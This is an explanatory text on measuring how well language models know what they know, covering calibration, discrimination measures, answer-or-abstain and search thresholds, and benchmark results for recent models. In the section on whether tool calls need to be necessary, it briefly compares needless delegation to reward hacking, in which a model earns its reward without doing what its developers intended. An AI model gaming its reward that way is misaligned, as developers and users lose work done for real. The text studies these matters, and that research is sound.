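The measure d'type2 is based on the assumption that each answer comes with some amount of internal evidence that it is right, and that this evidence forms one bell curve for right answers and another, of the same width, for wrong answers. d'type2 is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a position on it. For Model A, this gives 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. No threshold can separate Model B's right answers from its wrong ones, so its d'type2 is 0.

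Neither measure changes if every confidence moves up or down while the order stays the same. Model A would have the same AUROC if it gave 40% and 10% instead of 90% and 50%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which someone reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The discrimination is perfect, but anyone who believed the 99% would be badly misled.

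### Repairing calibration from outside

*Temperature scaling* shows how separate calibration and discrimination are. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, T. The temperature setting for generating text does the same, but here the aim is to correct the confidences. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher T makes them less extreme (*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, 2024). Researchers choose T on a separate set of questions with known answers, for example by minimising the log loss.

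Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective for classifiers of images and documents. Kadavath and colleagues tried it on a language model trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards responses people prefer. The model's probabilities looked badly calibrated, but setting T to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests.

Suppose Model A's confidences are P(True) values. For a choice between two options, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, between the logits. Dividing by 1.585 reduces the difference to 1.39, which corresponds to 80%, the accuracy of that group. But a confidence of 50% corresponds to a difference of 0, which stays at 0 when divided by any T, so the other group stays at 50% confidence and 30% accuracy. The ECE falls only to 0.08 and the Brier score to 0.196.

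A related method, *Platt scaling*, can also add a constant to the logit, which is enough to move the two groups to 80% and 30%. The ECE is then 0 and the Brier score 0.18. The AUROC is still 0.75 because neither method moves any answers from one group to the other.

Park and colleagues argue that such a correction doesn't improve self-knowledge, because it leaves the model unchanged. Training a model for calibration doesn't necessarily improve self-knowledge much either. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B with a method designed for calibration, its ECE fell to about 2%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, which made it similar to the invented Model B.

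### The trap in raw agreement

Park and colleagues show why it can be misleading to ask a model whether it knows the answer and count how often it is right about that. They give a model each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in two separate conversations, so that it can't see its answer before it assesses itself. One prompt asks for the answer. The other asks, "Do you know the answer to the following question?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No".

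*Raw alignment* is the share of questions where the model either replies "Yes" and answers correctly or replies "No" and answers incorrectly. For d'type2, the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions where the model replied "Yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for incorrectly answered questions. The table shows the results for eight models before the further training that Park and colleagues developed. The hit and false-alarm rates follow from the other rates in their paper.

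| | Accuracy | "Yes" replies | Raw alignment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d'type2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 82.20% | 81.87% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 92.59% | 84.66% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 96.34% | 90.71% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.43% | 36.20% | 61.65% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.67% | 18.22% | 62.70% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
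| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.86% | 53.81% | 53.30% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 53.74% | 14.60% | 49.57% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.53% | 19.12% | 52.75% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

GPT 5.2's result illustrates the calculation. The model replied "Yes" to 92.59% of the questions and got 12.25% of those wrong. It therefore replied "Yes" and was right on 81.25% of all questions, and replied "Yes" and was wrong on 11.34%. It got 85.24% of all questions right and 14.76% wrong, so the hit rate is 81.25/85.24 = 0.953 and the false-alarm rate is 11.34/14.76 = 0.768. The corresponding positions on the bell curve are 1.677 and 0.734, and the difference is 0.94.

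Gemini 3 Flash has the highest raw alignment in the table but the lowest d'type2 of the three commercial models. It knew most of the answers and nearly always replied "Yes", so its replies usually matched what it knew. But it also replied "Yes" to 88% of the questions it got wrong. If it had replied "Yes" to every question, its raw alignment would have risen to 92.68%. Every one of the eight models except Qwen2.5 7B would have had higher raw alignment if it had given the same reply every time ("Yes" if it got most questions right and "No" if it didn't).

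Park and colleagues regard a d'type2 of about 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as close to the ceiling. By that standard, the best models have moderate self-knowledge, and Gemma3 4B has almost none.

A higher d'type2 doesn't make a model's replies safe to act on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "No" to 47% of the questions it got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. But it got so few wrong that 82% of its "No" replies were to questions it then answered correctly. An agent that searched after every "No" would usually search for something it already knew. d'type2 doesn't reflect this, because it compares the two rates without accounting for how common right and wrong answers are.

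### Allowing for the difficulty of the questions

AUROC and d'type2 also depend on the questions. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who guesses at random between two options. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so nothing could distinguish them from the wrong ones. The person's measured self-knowledge must therefore be 0, however good it actually is.

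The same limit applies to Model A, but less severely. Suppose that its real chance of success is 0.8 on each of the 60 questions and 0.3 on each of the other 40, and that Platt scaling has corrected its confidences to those values. It now estimates p perfectly, but its AUROC is still 0.75, because luck decides which of the 60 it gets wrong. A model whose chances were all either 0 or 1 could reach an AUROC of 1. If Model B's real chance were 0.6 on every question, a constant 60% would be the best possible self-assessment. AUROC therefore depends both on how well a model knows its limits and on how much its real chance of success varies between questions.

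Psychologists developed *meta-d'* to deal with this problem in tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They first compute the ordinary, type-1 d', which measures how well the participant distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. Next, they work out what confidence ratings an ideal observer would give at various levels of d' if it used all the evidence behind its decisions. Meta-d' is the level at which the ideal observer's ratings best match the participant's. Dividing it by the type-1 d' gives the *M-ratio*. A participant with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. At an M-ratio of 1, the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the decisions, and at 0 they use none of it.

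Servajean and Servajean applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the". They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5, on at least 10,000 sentences per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the evidence available for its judgments.

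GPT-5's and DeepSeek's M-ratios did not differ significantly between tasks, but their AUROCs did, and were higher on tasks the models were better at. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that DeepSeek was better at assessing itself, when it was only better at its task.

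Most research on knowledge boundaries uses open questions, such as who scored a goal, which don't have the two fixed responses needed to compute a type-1 d'. Cacioli shows that if researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two responses, they compute d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness. The M-ratio then comes out close to 1 however well the model assesses itself. Park and colleagues chose d'type2 for this reason. Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that, even for suitable tasks, the M-ratio is not completely independent of ability or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

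Two measures labelled meta-d' lack the correction for difficulty that the name suggests. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes Park and colleagues' protocol as an estimate of meta-d', and Dai and Wang's formula for meta-d' is in effect the one for d'type2.

For open questions, Cacioli proposes a measure from information theory. It divides the information that confidence provides about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

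I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

Model A's confidence removes about 19% of the uncertainty, and Model B's removes none. For the four small models that Cacioli tested on TriviaQA, the figure ranged from 15% to 30%, and the most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the lowest. The measure works for any kind of question and adjusts for overall accuracy, but it doesn't adjust for luck, so Model A would still score 19% even if it knew its exact chances of being right.

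### Bins, bell curves and graders

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence on 50 questions and gets 46 right, and gives 90% on another 50 and gets 40 right. It is too cautious in the first group and too confident in the second. With bins ten points wide, both groups fall into the 80% to 90% bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 86%, so the ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, the ECE is 0.10. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

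Small bins cause the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence on ten questions will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Dai and Wang point out that verbal confidence makes this worse. When most of a model's stated confidence levels are one of three numbers, most bins contain few answers or none.

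AUROC doesn't need bins, but it suffers when a model uses only a few confidence levels, since every tie counts as half. If the bell-curve assumption behind d'type2 holds and confidence can take any value, the two measures should be related by

AUROC = Φ(d'type2 / √2).

Model A's d'type2 of 1.37 would then correspond to an AUROC of 0.83. Its actual AUROC is lower, at 0.75, because the model has only two confidence levels.

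Real models don't always fit the bell curves either. Park and colleagues also computed an AUROC from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For Qwen2.5 7B, the formula predicts 0.67 and they found 0.68. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, it predicts 0.56 but they found 0.67, so the smaller model's probabilities contained considerably more self-knowledge than its replies suggested. Cacioli tested the assumption of equal widths by comparing the spread of the evidence for wrong answers with the spread for right ones. If the widths were equal, the ratio would be 1, but it ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across the four models.

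d'type2 also breaks down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. A standard correction, which Dai and Wang use, adds half an answer to each cell of the table. If we count all of Model B's answers as high-confidence, the corrected rates are 60.5/61 and 40.5/41, and the formula gives a d'type2 of 0.15 to a model whose confidence carries no information. Very small values should therefore not count as evidence of self-knowledge when nearly all the replies are the same.

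Finally, every measure in this section depends on marking answers right or wrong, and grading errors can make a model look overconfident when it was right. Cacioli's original grading program often rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. Of the answers that human graders accepted, it rejected 53% for one model and 26% for another. After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and the model fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was.

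### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| What a researcher wants to know | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are answers given 80% confidence right 80% of the time? | Reliability diagram, ECE | Depends on the bins, and a constant confidence can get a perfect result |
| How good are the confidences as probabilities? | Brier score, log loss | Combines calibration and discrimination, and depends on accuracy |
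| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | Type-2 AUROC | Depends on the mix of questions and on how many confidence levels the model uses |
| Do "Yes" and "No" replies separate what the model gets right from what it gets wrong? | d'type2 | Assumes equal bell curves and ignores how common right answers are |
| How much of the evidence behind a decision does the confidence use? | M-ratio | Works properly only for tasks with two responses |
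| How much does confidence reduce uncertainty about correctness? | Cacioli's information measure | Does not allow for luck |

Researchers mainly need a measure of discrimination to find out whether a model can recognise the boundary of its knowledge. Cacioli ranked the four models by how much more accurate each became when it could abstain on questions where its confidence was low. This ranking exactly matched the ranking by the information measure, but not the ranking by accuracy. However, if a model uses a fixed confidence threshold, such as 80%, its confidence must also be well calibrated.

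## How sure should a model be before it answers?

An 80% threshold suits only some uses of a model, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A wrong answer about a Dutch striker usually does no harm. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has had an accident and asks how long they have to file a claim for damages. If the model answers wrongly, this person could lose the whole claim, but if it says "I don't know", they just have to call a lawyer.

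### The rule for answering or abstaining

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. This is at least 0 when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The penalty λ is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. If λ is 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 4, and 90% when λ is 9.

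Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the rule in this form, but it is much older than language models. Researchers call it Chow's rule, after Chow's work on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, including a paper of 1970. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the highest error probability that such a system should tolerate to a ratio of costs:

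(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right).

If the loss is 0 for rejecting, −1 for being right and λ for an error, the ratio is 1/(1 + λ), which gives the same threshold.

Only the differences between the payoffs matter, so a reward for abstaining works like a heavier penalty for errors. In their main experiment, Zong and colleagues tell models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%, whereas the threshold would be 50% if abstaining earned 0.

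A model can follow the rule without knowing its exact chance of being right. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. An inaccurate estimate changes the decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

### When the model can search

Now suppose that the model can also use a tool. Let r be its chance of being right after a search, and let k be the cost of the search in points. Searching is worth r − λ(1 − r) − k points on average, so answering alone is at least as good when

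p ≥ r − k / (1 + λ).

If r is 0.95 and k is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.90 when λ is 1 and 0.94 when λ is 9. With the heavier penalty, the deduction for searching is smaller relative to the stakes, so the model should search more often.

| Penalty λ | Lowest p for answering, no tool | Lowest p for answering, with search | Best choice below the cut-off, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | Search |
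| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Search |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Search |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Abstain |

When λ is 19, the model shouldn't search. It would still be wrong one time in twenty, and the penalties for those errors would cancel out everything it gained from its right answers, so deducting k for the search would leave it with a net loss. With these values of r and k, abstaining is better than searching whenever λ is above 17.

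A model with a 0.92 chance of naming Weghorst should therefore answer when λ is 1 and search when λ is 9, although it knows the same amount in both cases. Changing the stakes or the costs moves the best decision boundary without moving the knowledge boundary.

Zeng, You and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026). They show that a tool call is worthwhile only if the gain in reliability exceeds the added penalty for the call, relative to the reward for a right answer. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

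Researchers often choose the cost k themselves. Xu and colleagues subtract 0.2 points for using a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a call to a stronger reasoning model, to reflect increasing computation and delay. Their score has no penalty for wrong answers, so λ is 0. If each tool had an r of 0.95, the cut-offs would be 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35. A limit on calls can also determine k. Wu and colleagues note that an agent that can make only a fixed number of calls should use them on the questions where they help most. Whether the agent should search on one question then depends on the other questions.

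The reliability r also varies between questions. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with and without a search engine, and sorted the descriptions into three grades of factual accuracy. Searching raised the grade of 44% of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but lowered the grade of 32% of the 150 that were already good. A search can therefore fail to improve an answer even when the model's own knowledge is inadequate. To decide well, the model has to estimate r as well as p, and r depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it.

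### Are tool calls justified only when they are necessary?

Wang and colleagues, whose theory defines the knowledge boundary, take a stricter view of tools. They hold that a tool call is justified if and only if the model's own reasoning cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty. They call this condition *epistemic necessity*.

The Weghorst case is a problem for this view. If "reliably" means nine times out of ten, a 0.92 chance of answering correctly puts the question inside the model's knowledge boundary, so a search is unnecessary under the principle. But when λ is 9, answering alone scores 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 points on average, while searching scores 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.40. Following the principle would halve the agent's expected score. Following it can also mean searching when a guess would score higher. If p is 0.6, λ is 0 and a search loses 0.5 points, the agent can't answer reliably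 without searching, but a guess scores 0.60 points on average and a search only 0.45.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* counts an external query as over-delegation whenever the model's internal knowledge suffices, so its measure would treat the better decision at λ = 9 as an error.

Wang and colleagues could reply that "reliably" should depend on the stakes. They allow the threshold α in their decision rule to reflect risk tolerance, efficiency and the circumstances of deployment. If α equals r − k/(1 + λ), their rule gives the same decisions as the cost calculation. But "necessary" then just means "worth the cost", and the knowledge boundary depends on more than the model and its environment, which their definition doesn't allow.

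*Paying to Know* (2026), on shopping agents that buy product information, combines both ideas. It recommends that an agent pay for data only when it needs knowledge it lacks, and stop when another piece of data would be worth less than its price. The agent needs the price condition to rule out buying facts that it lacks but that cost too much.

Wang and colleagues reply that needless delegation stunts an agent's own abilities. Developers usually train agents by rewarding right final answers, however the agent reached them. If a tool reliably produces right answers, training reinforces the habit of calling it, and the agent gets little practice at reasoning unaided. Wang and colleagues compare this to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing what its developers intended.

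If they are right, each needless call carries a further penalty, d, and the cut-off becomes r − (k + d)/(1 + λ). In the Weghorst case with λ = 9, a d of 0.3 would lower the cut-off from 0.94 to 0.91, so the agent should answer alone after all. The argument can therefore justify fewer searches, but the agent still has to take the stakes into account.

The theory's inequality about epistemic effort is true by definition, and it doesn't favour reasoning over searching, since both kinds of effort count towards the same total. The case for "only when necessary" therefore rests on the empirical claim that delegation causes stagnation. Wang and colleagues argue for this claim from the way training works and report no experiment.

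When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards that depended only on the final answer, its average number of tool calls on competition mathematics problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. This shows that such training can encourage delegation to tools, but not that unaided reasoning stagnates. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with tools and one without, and compare how well they do without tools.

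The effect may also be limited, because the stagnation claim concerns tasks that the agent can already complete reliably. It has little room to improve on those, although practice might help it with harder tasks. The claim also applies only while the agent is learning. If a deployed model's parameters stay fixed, searching on a user's behalf doesn't deprive it of training. The principle is therefore more plausible as advice to developers about training than as a rule for an agent whose mistakes have serious consequences.

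### How many right answers to give up

Raising the threshold prevents errors, but it also makes the model withhold right answers. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

The two invented models from the discussion of calibration have different curves. Model A got 48 of 60 questions right at 90% confidence and 12 of 40 at 50%. Its risk is 40% if it answers everything and 20% if it answers only the 60 questions it was more confident about. Model B got 60 of 100 right, always at 60% confidence, so its expected risk is 40% at any coverage.

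The *area under the accuracy-rejection curve* (AUARC) summarises the same information in one number. Researchers discard answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and average the accuracy of the remaining answers across all steps. If we break ties at random, Model A scores 0.75 and Model B scores 0.60. A model with the same accuracy whose confidence perfectly separated right from wrong answers would score 0.91. AUARC also rises with overall accuracy, so a model that got 95% of questions right would score about 0.95 even if its confidence were random.

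As a model raises its confidence threshold for answering, it loses more right answers for each error it prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. Suppose a well-calibrated model has confidences spread over the whole range. If its confidence threshold is 50%, about half of the answers it would give up by raising the threshold slightly are wrong. At 90%, only about one in ten is wrong, so it loses about nine right answers for every error it prevents.

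A model can achieve low risk by answering very few questions, so low risk alone doesn't show that it abstains on the right ones. Zong and colleagues ask the model for its best guess whenever it abstains. They add the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, and subtract 1. The result is 0 if abstention is unrelated to whether the model would have been right, and 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right one. Model A scores 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5 if it withholds its 40 lower-confidence answers.

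Researchers tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. When the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. When the researchers instead kept the answers with the highest stated confidence, these covered 56% of the questions and 32% of them were wrong. The prompt led to a lower error rate but scored 0.35 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.48 for selecting by confidence, because it made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right.

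### Does the decision follow from the confidence?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues measure whether a model acts on the confidence it states. *Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the threshold rule, using its stated confidence as p. *Regret* is the number of expected points that the model gives up by departing from the rule. If its confidence is c and the threshold is τ, its regret on that question is

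(1 + λ) × |c − τ|,

and it is 0 when the model follows the rule. For example, if λ is 9 and a model answers with 60% confidence, it can expect to lose 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 points instead of getting 0 for abstaining, so its regret is 3. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a *normalised regret* of 0.3, which is the distance between its confidence and the threshold.

Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right. A model that answered everything with 100% confidence would have perfect policy consistency and no regret, even if every answer were wrong. So researchers also need to count the points a model actually earns. The table shows the totals over 100 questions if each invented model follows the rule exactly. In the fourth column, Model A's confidences are corrected to 80% and 30%.

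| Penalty λ | Threshold | Model A | Model A, corrected | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −48 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 2, Model A answers the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident, gaining 48 points and losing 24. Its overconfidence does no harm here, because its confidence of 90% and its actual accuracy of 80% are both above the threshold. Model B abstains on every question and scores 0, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

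When λ is 8, the threshold lies between 80% and 90%. Model A answers the same 60 questions and scores 48 − 96 = −48 points, although its policy consistency is perfect and its regret is 0. With correct confidences, it would abstain. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule also performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

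### What calibration guarantees

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call predictions *decision-calibrated* for a set of tasks if a decision-maker can use them to calculate correctly, in advance, the average loss from any decision rule suited to one of those tasks. If a model's predictions are decision-calibrated for the choice between answering and abstaining, then on average no other confidence threshold does better than the one calculated from the payoffs, and the model's actual score matches the score it should expect.

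Model A fails on both counts when λ is 8. At 90% confidence, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points per answer, or 6 points in total, but it loses 48. A higher threshold would have avoided the loss. When λ is 1, Model B's expected score is 20 points, and it scores 20.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of confidence is equivalent to decision calibration for tasks in which a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a loss of β, somewhere between 0 and 1. Apart from the scale, this is the scoring system above, with β = 1/(1 + λ). A calibrated model can therefore use the threshold rule with any penalty. The guarantee also covers searching if r is the same for every question, because a search then has a fixed loss, as abstaining does. If r varies, the model also needs a good estimate of how much the search will help.

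Miscalibration harms some decisions more than others. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduced a measure called Calibration Decision Loss, which *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes as the most that correcting the predictions could improve the payoff in any decision task. Model A's confidence is 10 percentage points too high in one group of answers and 20 in the other, but no single threshold lies in both gaps, so at most one of these errors affects its decisions at any given penalty. When the decision is whether to answer or abstain, the greatest loss is 0.08 per question after division by 1 + λ, which occurs at λ = 1.

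Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, emphasises that acting on calibrated predictions is guaranteed to be optimal only on average, and only among policies that use nothing but the predictions. When λ is 2, abstaining on every question is optimal for Model B in this sense, although it withholds 60 right answers.

An average can also hide differences between subjects. A model could be overconfident about football and underconfident about chemistry, and still be well calibrated across the two combined. Someone who asked it only about football would get more wrong answers than its confidence suggested.

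## How well do language models know what they know?

How well a threshold rule works depends on how accurate its probability is. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an early, fairly optimistic study of whether language models can supply that probability. They tested four models with between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters. Apart from one quick experiment, these were *pretrained* models, which had only learned to continue text. Today's chat models have also gone through *post-training*, in which developers reward the responses they want and train the model to follow instructions.

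### The 2022 results

Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out an option instead of its letter, and much worse when the last option was "none of the above". The model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help.

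That failure is relevant to self-knowledge. A model can pick George Washington over Michael Jackson as the first US president just by comparing the two. To reject every option, it needs some way to tell whether the best one is good enough. An agent needs the same ability when deciding whether to trust its own answer.

The models did better when they judged one answer at a time, using P(True). When the largest model rated an answer as more likely true than false, the answer was right far more often than its answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. Without several worked examples, the ratings separated right from wrong answers quite well but were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, for instance, the model rated almost all of its answers above 50%. Worked examples mostly corrected the calibration but improved the separation less.

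The researchers trained the models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, from the question alone. The table shows results on new questions for two versions of the largest model, the first trained only on trivia and the second on the first four kinds of task listed. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the missing word at the end of a passage. GSM8k consists of school maths problems, and neither version was trained on it.

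| | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model trained only on trivia could tell very well which arithmetic problems it would get right, but the probabilities it gave were far off. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every passage a low P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%. On tasks other than trivia, it mostly underestimated its chance of being right. After training on four tasks, it was better calibrated on GSM8k, but its remaining errors there were mostly overestimates. A correction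 that works for one kind of task can therefore shift the estimates in the wrong direction on another.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to context. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%. Correct hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), and hints taken from other problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model.

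### What post-training changed

In the one quick experiment on a post-trained model, the model's probabilities looked badly calibrated until the researchers changed the temperature. This didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on whatever gets the most reward. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar effect in a much stronger model. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match worse.

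This gave researchers a reason to ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers. Kadavath and colleagues had tried training models to state a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidences post-trained models stated were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidences were generally too high. Both findings can be true, because stated confidences can be better calibrated than distorted token probabilities and still be too high.

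More recent models have the same problem. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the uncertainty that leading models express, whether as a percentage or with a phrase like "It is likely that", still mostly doesn't match their internal uncertainty.

### Stated confidence in 2025 models

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence in each answer. They tested factual knowledge with SimpleQA and mathematics with BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

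| | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | BeyondAIME accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 29.9% | 0.32 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
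| o4-mini | – | – | – | 52.7% | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error was almost the same as its share of wrong answers, as we would expect if it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. GPT-5's accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower, but its confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

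The other models look worse when judged by Brier score. A model that stated its overall accuracy after every answer, like the invented Model B, would have a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 clearly beat this baseline (0.178 against 0.246), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking only roughly matched its baseline (0.214 against 0.213), and Grok 4 did worse than its baseline (0.327 against 0.250). Claude's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Rescaling its stated confidence outside the model could recover much of that benefit.

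The results also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was more informative in mathematics than on facts, while GPT-5's was more informative on facts. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so small differences between models on it mean little, but the gap between Gemini's two AUROCs is large enough to show that a single test isn't a good guide to a model's overall self-knowledge. Dai and Wang compared confidence scales and found that the way a model is asked for its confidence matters too.

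### More knowledge, not always fewer guesses

The most useful figures for the newest models come from *AA-Omniscience*, which measures how much a model knows separately from how often it guesses wrongly. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics and did not let them use tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The prompt told models to answer only if they were confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong.

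The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which also include partly right answers and abstentions. It follows that

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy),

so any two of the three figures give the third. In the table, "≈" marks figures calculated in this way. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

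| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ≈ −6 | ≈ 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈ 49% | 5 | ≈ 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ≈ −10 | ≈ 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | ≈ 49% | 33 | ≈ 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | ≈ 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | ≈ 73% | 43 | ≈ 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈ 57% | 67 | ≈ 13% |

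The first three rows are from the original tests in November 2025, when only three models had a net score above 0. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. The penalty λ is 1 in this test, so a model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right would have an expected score of at least 0 if it followed the 50% threshold. Most of the models scored below 0, so either their estimates were inaccurate or they didn't act on them.

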